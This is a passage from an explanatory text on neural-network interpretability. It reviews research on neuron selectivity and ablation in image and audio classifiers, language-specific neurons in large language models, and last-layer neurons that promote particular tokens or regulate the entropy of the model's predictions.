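Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, then

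selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose average activation is 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active on only one class.

The index measures trigger specificity only roughly, because it compares averages. Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, and a unit fires at strength 10 on five of the cat images and on 1% of all other images. Its averages are 1 and 0.1, so its selectivity is 0.82. But the unit misses 90% of the cat images, and about 500 of the 505 images it fires on show something else. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found the same problem in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most selective units missed many images of their class, fired on many images of other classes,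 or both.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. For each unit, they compared its selectivity with how much the network's test loss rose after ablation.

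The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in the digit network, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Ablating selective units in the ImageNet network did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that researchers who study a network through its most selective units may misunderstand how it works.

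Selectivity rose towards the later layers, while ablation did more damage in the early ones. Pooling the layers could therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

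In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units cumulatively, because several units in a network often carry similar information and the network can lose one without much harm. Within single layers of networks with ReLU activations, removing the more selective units did more damage. Across whole networks, however, a related selectivity measure predicted importance poorly, as in the earlier study. They explain the difference as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

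### Measuring the worst-hit class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to overall accuracy as the outcome measure, because a unit that helps the network recognise one class out of hundreds can't affect it much, however important the unit is to that class. They therefore also recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any single class.

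A version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene has a unit that responds to beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, those two drops amount to 76 images, roughly half of the net loss of about 146 over all 73,000 images. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class when ablated.

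The invented example below shows how an average hides such losses. The classifier has 100 equally common classes, and each entry is the percentage-point change in accuracy after ablating one unit.

| | Unit P (selective) | Unit Q (unselective) | Unit R (selective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses | −40 | −0.5 | −40 |
| Harbours | −10 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Each of the other 98 classes | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
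| Average over all classes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.01 |

Removing either P or R lowers the classifier's accuracy on lighthouses by 40 points. Overall accuracy falls equally when P or Q is removed, and hardly changes when R is removed. In the real networks, some classes unrelated to the ablated unit also improved slightly, as in R's column.

Zhou and colleagues found a negative correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop, which Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put at about −0.22. A drop counts here as a negative change in accuracy, as in the table, where the selective unit P has a worst change of −40 and the unselective unit Q one of −0.5. The correlation therefore means that more selective units do more damage to their worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues counted damage as positive, so their −0.428 for CIFAR-10 means the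 opposite.

The two groups also disagree about how strong the relationship is. Zhou and colleagues consider selectivity a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. Barrett and colleagues call the correlation relatively weak, since some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. A correlation of −0.22 means that selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units, which favours Barrett and colleagues' view.

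The largest of 365 accuracy drops is also likely to be above zero even if ablation only changes a few answers at random. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions in the layer's activation space, using the same projection as in directional ablation. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than ablating single units did, so the units' effects are not just an artefact of taking the maximum. In another test, removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

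Ablating a unit does not always do the most harm to its preferred class. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the most harmed class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. The model was right for only 38% of units from networks it had not seen, though this is far better than guessing.

### Narrow triggers that serve many classes

The bed unit suggests one reason for these errors, since its trigger is an object found in several kinds of scene. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found more examples in VGG-16, a larger scene classifier. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing these four units, out of 512, lowered accuracy in classifying scenes as ski resorts or not from 81.4% to 64.0%. Zeroing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%,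 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Removing those 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. If the classes are equally common, losing one completely would lower the average by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the 0.7-point loss must have fallen on scenes other than ski resorts. The units were therefore not specific to ski resorts, although they were necessary for recognizing them.

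In the same network, the units that best matched a recognisable concept were also among the four most important units for more classes than other units were. A unit can have a narrow trigger, such as snow, and an output that affects many classes. *Are there any 'object detectors'* suggests that the triggers may be less specific than their labels imply. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered only to particular classes and some that didn't matter at all.

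### Changing selectivity during training

Ablating a unit in a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and *raised* accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at α = 5.

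A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same class signal over combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity in each layer. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network, rather than just moving it from single units to combinations.

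These results show that image classifiers can work well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. An ordinary classifier may still rely on its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty learns different weights and may solve the task in another way.

The timing of the penalty mattered. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

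A strong penalty (α = −20) on the early and intermediate layers clearly reduced accuracy when it applied from the start of training. When it began after one to five epochs, the network learned almost as well as without it. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that later layers initially use class signals from earlier layers as a crude shortcut, and that the selective units in the earlier layers are remnants of this phase. They found that early and late layers had similar representations at the beginning of training, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

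Ablating selective units in the early and intermediate layers did more damage early in training than later, although the pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. Ablating random units in these layers did even more damage throughout training. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones. Depth therefore explains part of the disagreement over selectivity, since units near the output have to distinguish the classes.

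### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied the same approach to sound. Their model learned without class labels, by predicting hidden parts of recordings, so it was never trained to recognise the genres and emotions in the tests. A linear classifier, trained afterwards, assigns classes from the model's output.

To find class-specific neurons, they calculated the share of clips in each class on which a neuron's activation was positive. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is low when a few classes account for most of the firing. With ten music genres, the entropy is 0.69 for a neuron that fires equally often on two genres and never on the others, and 2.30 for one that fires equally often on all ten. They kept neurons with low entropy that also fired often on the class in question.

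The ablations targeted neurons that met these criteria for two classes. In a test on emotional speech, 22 of the model's 36,864 neurons met them for both anger and happiness. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on both emotions and barely changed accuracy on the other four. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. This is evidence that the chosen neurons matter for classifying the two emotions, but not that any of them is specific to anger. Both emotions involve high arousal, so the neurons may respond to excited voices in general.

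In the music test, Kawamura and colleagues zeroed 26 neurons that classical music and jazz had in common. They report that this improved performance on country and pop. Random ablation had no effect, so the chosen neurons again had the clearer influence. Zeroing a neuron changes nothing if its activation is already zero, so at least some of the 26 must have had non-zero activations on country or pop clips. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons and mislabelled some clips as a result. If so, the neurons affected decisions about genres other than classical and jazz.

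### The missing write direction

All of these experiments relate a unit's trigger to the accuracy the network loses when the unit is ablated. They don't measure the unit's write direction, so they can't show whether other units supply the same signal. The number of classes that lose accuracy roughly indicates how many decisions use the unit's output, but only on images where the unit is active.

The meaning of "write direction" also depends on the network. AlexNet has no residual stream, and each unit has its own channel, so zeroing a channel removes only that unit's activation. Signals from different units do not mix until the next layer combines the channels. ResNet-50 adds the output of each block of layers to a running sum. Ranadive and colleagues appear to have zeroed channels of that sum, which would also remove what earlier blocks had written to those channels. If so, their method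 is closer to directional ablation than to neuron ablation.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, measured at least the size of neurons' outputs. They studied a model that fills in missing parts of radar images, which are degraded by a grainy noise called speckle. Replacing the noisy activations of 36 speckle-selective neurons with those from a clean version of the image made the reconstruction slightly worse. Doing the same to 64 other neurons in the model's first MLP layer recovered 44% of the quality lost to speckle.

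Singh and Krishna tested whether the 64 neurons helped only because the change in their activations was large. They multiplied this change by the layer's output weights to get the vector it adds to the stream. They then compared clean activations from the correct scene with clean activations from a different scene, scaled so that both vectors had the same length. The correct scene again recovered 44% of the lost quality, while the wrong scene made the reconstruction worse by 20% of that loss. At equal vector length, the effect therefore depended on which combination of the neurons' write directions was added to the stream.

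## Neurons that respond to one language

Language is a convenient property for testing how narrow a neuron's trigger is, because texts are easy to label as French or German. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) searched the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for single neurons whose activation distinguishes languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's records, then picked the neuron whose average best separated French passages from the others.

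### One French neuron and one German neuron

The French neuron fires on French text and hardly at all on other text, though it does respond to French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues ablated it by setting it to zero on every token of every text. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other kinds of text. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the largest may spread the same function over more neurons.

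The 8% is good evidence that the small model uses the neuron when it processes French. The lack of damage on other text is much weaker evidence, because the neuron barely activates there.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked more closely at the output of a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model. They fixed its activation at its average on English text, which raised the loss on German text by over 10%, and then split this effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but gave all later layers the activations they would have had without the ablation, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron in place and gave the later layers the activations they have when it is ablated.

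The direct and indirect effects were both large. The direct effect comes from the neuron's write direction, which strongly raises the logits of 188 frequent German tokens and barely changes those of 188 frequent English ones. The indirect effect comes at least partly from neurons in later layers that detect common German token sequences and predict how they continue. These neurons fire only if the German neuron has also fired.

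Suppose a later neuron needs a total input of 5 to fire. It gets 3 from the first two tokens of a common German sequence and 4 from the German neuron. It therefore fires when the sequence appears in German text. Neither input is enough alone, so it does not fire when the same two tokens appear in English text or when German text lacks the sequence. Ablating the German neuron stops the later neuron from firing even on the right sequence, and the model loses a prediction that the German neuron's own output would not have made. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this arrangement keeps unrelated text from activating the later neurons by accident.

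Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences, each placed after 20 randomly chosen frequent German tokens. The sequences were selected because the neuron mattered for them, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's performance on German depends on this mechanism.

The neuron's trigger developed before its effect on the output. The neuron could distinguish German from English early in training, at about the same time as the model learned the 189 sequences. Ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at the 20th saved checkpoint, but by over 10% at the 100th. Its trigger had improved only a little in between, but later layers had come to rely on its signal. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that were good German detectors at some point in training, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

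Many components read the German neuron's output, so it is not specific in the sense of having few readers. It may be specific in function, since all the readers identified so far help to predict German. Quirke and colleagues are unsure whether the neuron also contributes to other mechanisms, and they did not test whether other components write along the same direction. If another component did so in an English text, it could trigger German continuations, and ablating the German neuron would not reveal this.

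### Selecting neurons by how they fire

Larger models have too many language-related neurons to study one by one. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, select whole sets with a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They run a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and record p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is positive. They then compute the entropy of these shares, as Kawamura and colleagues later did for classes of sound:

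q_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_n ln q_n)

With seven languages, LAPE is 0 for a neuron that fires on only one of them and 1.95 for a neuron that fires equally often on all seven. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assign each one to every language on which it fires often enough. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it must fire on more than 51.5% of a language's tokens.

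A neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages has a LAPE of 1.06. If that is low enough for selection, the neuron counts as French only, because its rate on Spanish is below the threshold. But ablating it would still change the residual stream at 30% of Spanish tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE can also assign a neuron to several languages and still treat it as specific to all of them. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more cautious term "language-associated" for neurons selected with LAPE.

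The LAPE formula doesn't include a neuron's write direction, so two neurons that fire on the same tokens have the same LAPE, even if one promotes French words and the other promotes line breaks.

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in that language. They also had the 70-billion-parameter version answer translated questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the drop in average grade, calculated from their results.

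| Neurons zeroed | Drop in that language | Largest drop in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.62 (French) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 1.09 (Chinese) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 1.02 (Spanish) |

Zeroing random neurons changed no grade by more than 0.26, so the selected neurons matter. But when the neurons selected for three of the six languages were zeroed, another language's grade fell slightly more than the target's. French and Spanish are closely related, and Chinese and Japanese share characters and about a quarter of their selected neurons. Vietnamese and Spanish have much less in common, but zeroing the Vietnamese neurons damaged Spanish, so some of them must be at least weakly active on Spanish text. The damage may also have grown as the model generated text, because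 each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next word.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution to the output

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can fire on a language without being necessary for the model's performance in that language. They define a language-specific neuron by the damage that removing it does. To find candidates, they use relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output and divides credit for it among the neurons. For each language, they choose neurons whose credit has an unusually heavy-tailed distribution, with extreme values on a few texts. They use ablation only to test this selection, by zeroing the chosen set and measuring accuracy in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

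This method does take some account of output, because a neuron earns credit only if later layers or the logits use what it writes.

To score the result, Le and Li combine two quantities. Let D be the drop in accuracy on the target language, M the largest drop on any other language and S the accuracy on the target language before ablation. They count improvements as zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

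precision = D / (D + M)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on Vietnamese from 0.3722 to 0.2233, a drop (D) of 0.1489. Among the other languages, English had the largest drop (M), 0.1062, from 0.4579 to 0.3517. Precision is 0.1489 / 0.2551 = 0.584, recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.475.

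The next table gives all the drops in percentage points. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Target and selection method | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LAPE | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| English, CRANE | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| English, random | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
| Chinese, LAPE | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
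| Chinese, random | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
| Vietnamese, random | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |

The neurons CRANE finds matter far more for English and Vietnamese than the ones LAPE finds. Le and Li report that CRANE beats both LAPE and random selection in every setting, but their Chinese results contradict this. Ablating CRANE's Chinese neurons damaged Chinese less than ablating random neurons did, and it damaged Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese.

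Even the Vietnamese result is only partly specific. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Removing the Vietnamese neurons reduced the model to guessing on Vietnamese, but it also cut the model's advantage over guessing by about half in English and two thirds in Chinese. The Vietnamese test measures reading comprehension, while the other two consist of exam questions, so some of the differences between languages may be due to the tasks.

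LangSpec-F1 rises with the amount of damage as well as with specificity. An ablation that reduced the model to guessing in all three languages would score 0.53 for English, well above CRANE's 0.33. Le and Li also zeroed the same Vietnamese neurons in the chat version of the model, where accuracy fell by 12.0 points on Vietnamese and 2.9 on English, the next worst affected language. The drop on Vietnamese was about four times the drop on English, compared with 1.4 times in the original model. But the score fell from 0.475 to 0.432 because the damage to Vietnamese was smaller.

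### Neurons that are quiet on English

When Le and Li removed the English neurons that LAPE selected, English accuracy hardly changed. One reason, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, is that some neurons distinguish English from other languages by being near zero on English and active on the others. LAPE measures only how often an activation is positive, so it can easily miss these neurons.

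For each neuron, the study makes a histogram of the whole range of activations in each of seven languages and measures how much the histograms overlap. It selects neurons whose histograms for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap very little with the rest. It then ablates these neurons by setting their activations either to zero or to their average over the other languages, the off-target mean.

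In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, as in the formula for gated neurons given earlier. In its main experiments, the study measures and replaces only the first factor, the gate. If g(x) is the gate, u(x) the other factor and c the replacement value, the residual stream changes by

(c − g(x)) u(x) w

If the gate is already near zero, setting it to zero makes little difference, but setting it to the off-target mean can make a large one.

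The English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fit this description. On English text, their average gate value is typically about 0.5 standard deviations from zero, and it is negative for 70% of them. Their averages on English and on the other languages differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 in the two other models the study profiled. The table shows how much each ablation raised the loss per token on Wikipedia text in the target language.

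| Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Number | Set to zero | Set to off-target mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, LAPE | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| English, distribution-aware | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French, distribution-aware | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish, distribution-aware | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |

A rise of 1.466 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to 23% of its former value, while a rise of 0.011 lowers it by about 1%. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the 188 neurons are unrelated to English.

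But the off-target mean also adds output that these neurons don't normally produce on English text. They normally write very little there, and the model performs almost as well when they write nothing. The damage appears when the experimenter makes them write what they usually write in other languages, so this is probably spoofing rather than deletion, in the terms used earlier. The result shows that their output can disrupt the model's English, but it doesn't show that the model needs them for English.

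A steering experiment supports this reading. The researchers tried to make the model switch languages by setting neurons for the original language to their off-target mean and neurons for the new language to their usual level in that language. When they steered away from English, the output was in the intended language 75% of the time using English neurons with negative averages, 15% using those with positive averages, and 1% using LAPE's English neurons. When they steered towards English, the rates were 97% with LAPE's neurons and 71% with the negative-average neurons. The negative-average neurons seem to carry a signal that the text should be in a language other than English. Their trigger is broad by this reference's definition, since they are active on most of the languages tested and quiet on one.

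The distance between the off-target mean and zero doesn't fully explain the difference in damage. For the English neurons, the off-target mean is about three times as far from the usual value as zero is, but replacement with the mean did over a hundred times as much damage. The French and Spanish results are harder to explain because those neurons' off-target means are within 0.03 of zero on average, so the two ablations should be nearly the same. Yet replacement with the mean did four times as much damage on French and eleven times as much on Spanish. A few unusual neurons in each set might account for this, since an average over hundreds of neurons would hide them.

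To check whether the large effects came simply from moving activations a long way, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, which is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters. However, the control does not equalise the length of the vector added to the residual stream, because that length also depends on u(x) and w.

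Ablating the selected neurons did little damage to other languages, raising loss by an average of 0.006. This is largely because the method sets each neuron to its off-target mean, the fixed value with the smallest average squared distance from its activations in those languages, and so barely changes them. Like the French neuron's inactivity on English text, this result reflects the neurons' activations, not their write directions.

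Neurons that respond to a pair of languages also help explain some of the overlap between languages in earlier studies. Only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B separated Chinese from all the other languages, and replacing them raised the loss on Chinese by 0.009. Another 232 separated Chinese and Japanese together from the rest, and replacing them raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A method that must assign each neuron to one language would count the effect on the other language as a side effect.

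The results also hold for a task that is the same in every language. On a reading comprehension test, replacing the neurons selected for one language in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points and left average accuracy in the others unchanged. Replacing the neurons selected by LAPE lowered accuracy in the target language by 2.8 points, although LAPE selected more neurons.

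### What happens when language neurons are switched on

Activating a neuron on text where it is otherwise silent tests the effect of its write direction, which removing it there cannot do. Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for a language to their average activation in that language. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 then answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 99% of the time, up from 40%. Answer quality rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

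Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, repeated this kind of test under more realistic conditions. They used four models trained to follow instructions, and their prompts named the language of the answer. They ranked neurons by how well their activations identified a language, took the 1,000 at each end of the ranking, and set each to its median value on text in that language.

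They report that this reduced the share of answers in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average. The 48 results in their main table average a larger reduction, about 2.5 percentage points, but two results for one model in Japanese account for most of it. In many cases the intervention made words of the target language more probable without making any of them the most probable word, so the model still produced a word from another language.

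The intervention also changed what the answers said. Xie and colleagues measured how close each answer was in meaning to a reference answer before and after the intervention, using a metric that works across languages. For Japanese questions given to Llama-3-8B, the language of the answer changed in 16% of cases, but its similarity to the reference changed noticeably in 37%. At least 21% of the answers therefore changed in content but stayed in the same language. About half of these changes were improvements.

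If the neurons' output affected only the choice of language, an answer already in Japanese should have kept its meaning. The result is evidence that the 2,000 neurons together write into directions that the model also uses to determine content, though a few neurons with widely used outputs could be responsible for most of the change. Fixing any 2,000 activations at constant values might also disturb the content. Switching on 2,000 random neurons, with changes of the same size in the residual stream, would show how much of the effect is specific to language neurons.

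## Last-layer neurons that promote one answer and those that shift all tokens

The experiments on language neurons show little about what those neurons output. For neurons near the end of a model, researchers can work out much of this from the weights, because a last-layer neuron's output passes only through a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

### Reading a write direction through the unembedding

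Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. Their unembedding vectors are (0, 4, 0) for "the", (0, 2, 0) for "a", (5, 0, 0) for "an" and (0, −6, 0) for "zebra". The stream is (8, 6, 0), and the final normalisation divides it by its length, 10. The logits are then 2.4, 1.2, 4.0 and −3.6, and "an" has a probability of 79%.

The table shows the direct effect three neurons would have on these logits. Each entry is the dot product of the added vector with the token's unembedding vector, divided by 10.

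| Vector added | the | a | an | zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P: (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron F: (0, 3, 0) | +1.2 | +0.6 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Neuron E: (0, 0, 7.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron P promotes one word. Neuron F promotes common words and suppresses a rare one. Neuron E adds the longest vector but seems to have no effect.

For a real neuron, the same calculation gives one number per token, or 50,257 numbers in GPT-2. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between these numbers matter. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these differences with LogitVar, the variance across tokens of the cosine similarity between the neuron's write direction and each unembedding vector. LogitVar is 0.19 for P, 0.69 for F and 0 for E. A low value therefore identifies neurons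 like E, but a high value doesn't mean that a neuron promotes a single token. To find outputs dominated by a few tokens, Gerstner and Schütze use the kurtosis of the same cosines, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

In earlier layers, the projection can miss most of what a neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points and finds that 1 to 5% of neurons fire on the same inputs in different copies. Some of these universal neurons switch attention heads off. Inactive heads tend to attend to the first token of the text, where they pick up little information. The researchers tested one layer 4 neuron by deleting its contribution from the input of a single layer 5 head only. They found that the more strongly the neuron fired, the more the head attended to the first token and the smaller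 the head's output was. A list of the tokens that the neuron promotes would not show this effect.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) matches neurons by when they fire, so "universal" describes their trigger. Ablating all the universal neurons in a layer raised the loss far more than ablating the others, especially in the first layer. These neurons evidently matter to the model, but a rise in overall loss can come from many kinds of output.

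### The neuron that promotes "an"

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 Large predicts "a" or "an" before it produces the next word. In their prompt, someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something. The model gives "an" a probability of 64% as the next token. When they replaced the apple tree with a lemon tree, "a" became more likely than "an".

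They then ran the lemon prompt again, giving one neuron at a time the activation it had on the apple prompt. If D is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the score is

recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

Replacing the activation of neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference. Replacing the activations of that layer's whole MLP recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the layer contributed nothing on balance.

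This experiment does the reverse of an ablation by inserting the neuron's signal where it is missing. In this pair of prompts, the signal is enough to close half the gap between "a" and "an". The experiment doesn't show how much the model would lose without the neuron, since other neurons also write towards "an" and could make up part of the loss.

Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The neuron fired most strongly on tokens that come just before "an". The stronger its activation, the more often the model predicted "an", and at the highest activations it always did. The trigger is narrow, since "an" makes up only about 0.12% of the text, but it is not tied to any particular subject.

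The neuron's write direction has its largest dot product with "an", but its dot products with "An" and with versions without the preceding space are also large. To find cleaner pairs of neurons and tokens, Miller and Neo multiply two margins: how far the neuron's dot product with the token exceeds the next best neuron's, and how far it exceeds the neuron's dot product with its next best token. If the neuron's dot product with the token is 9, the next best neuron's is 5 and the next best token's is 6, the score is (9 − 5) × (9 − 6) = 12. The score is high only if one neuron promotes the token much more than other neurons do *and* that neuron mainly promotes that token. An earlier search that used only the margin over other neurons had found a neuron for "though" that also promotes "however".

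Even this score is incomplete. Attention heads or several weaker neurons together may also promote the token, and later layers may cancel the neuron's output. Four layers follow the one with the "an" neuron. The dot product also gives the effect per unit of activation, so a neuron with a high score may have little influence if it only fires weakly.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied what activates neurons of this kind. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most strongly, then found the attention heads whose output best matched its input weights. One neuron that promotes "number" receives input from one head in phrases about rankings, such as "number one", and from another in phrases such as "mobile number". The neuron therefore responds to several separate contexts but has the same output in all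 of them. Ablating it would affect predictions about telephone numbers as well as rankings, which a researcher who saw only the ranking examples might not expect.

Neo and colleagues checked these links by zeroing the heads. The probability of the promoted token fell more on prompts where the head had been activating the neuron than on other prompts. The difference was statistically significant in three sizes of GPT-2, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads have the same effect or compensate when one is missing. Most heads were harder to describe than the "number" examples. When GPT-4 used a written description of a head to predict which prompts would activate it, its average score in GPT-2 Large was about 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

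### Entropy neurons

Some last-layer neurons, like neuron E in the table, have long output vectors but hardly affect any logit directly. Training normally penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that these weights must be doing something useful. They call these entropy neurons because the neurons change the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

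The mechanism has four steps:

1. The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. Almost all of this vector lies in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its stream, and about a dozen of them have almost no effect on any logit.
3. The final normalisation subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The added vector increases the standard deviation, so everything else in the stream shrinks.
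4. The differences between logits shrink by the same factor, and the probabilities become more even.

In the example above, neuron E changes the stream from (8, 6, 0) to (8, 6, 7.5), which lengthens it from 10 to 12.5. Every logit falls to 80% of its former value. The probability of "an" drops from 79% to 72%, and that of "the" rises from 16% to 20%. The order of the four words stays the same.

To test whether real neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated them one at a time and measured the average absolute change in loss, the total effect. They then repeated the ablation but kept the divisor in the normalisation at its original value. The change that remains is the direct effect. The share of the effect that runs through the normalisation is

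1 − direct effect / total effect

The researchers compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Small direct effects were expected, because the researchers chose these six neurons for their weak influence on the logits, but the experiment also showed that the neurons still changed the loss through the normalisation.

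Across all the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 small, those with the largest share of their output in the ignored directions also acted most through the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

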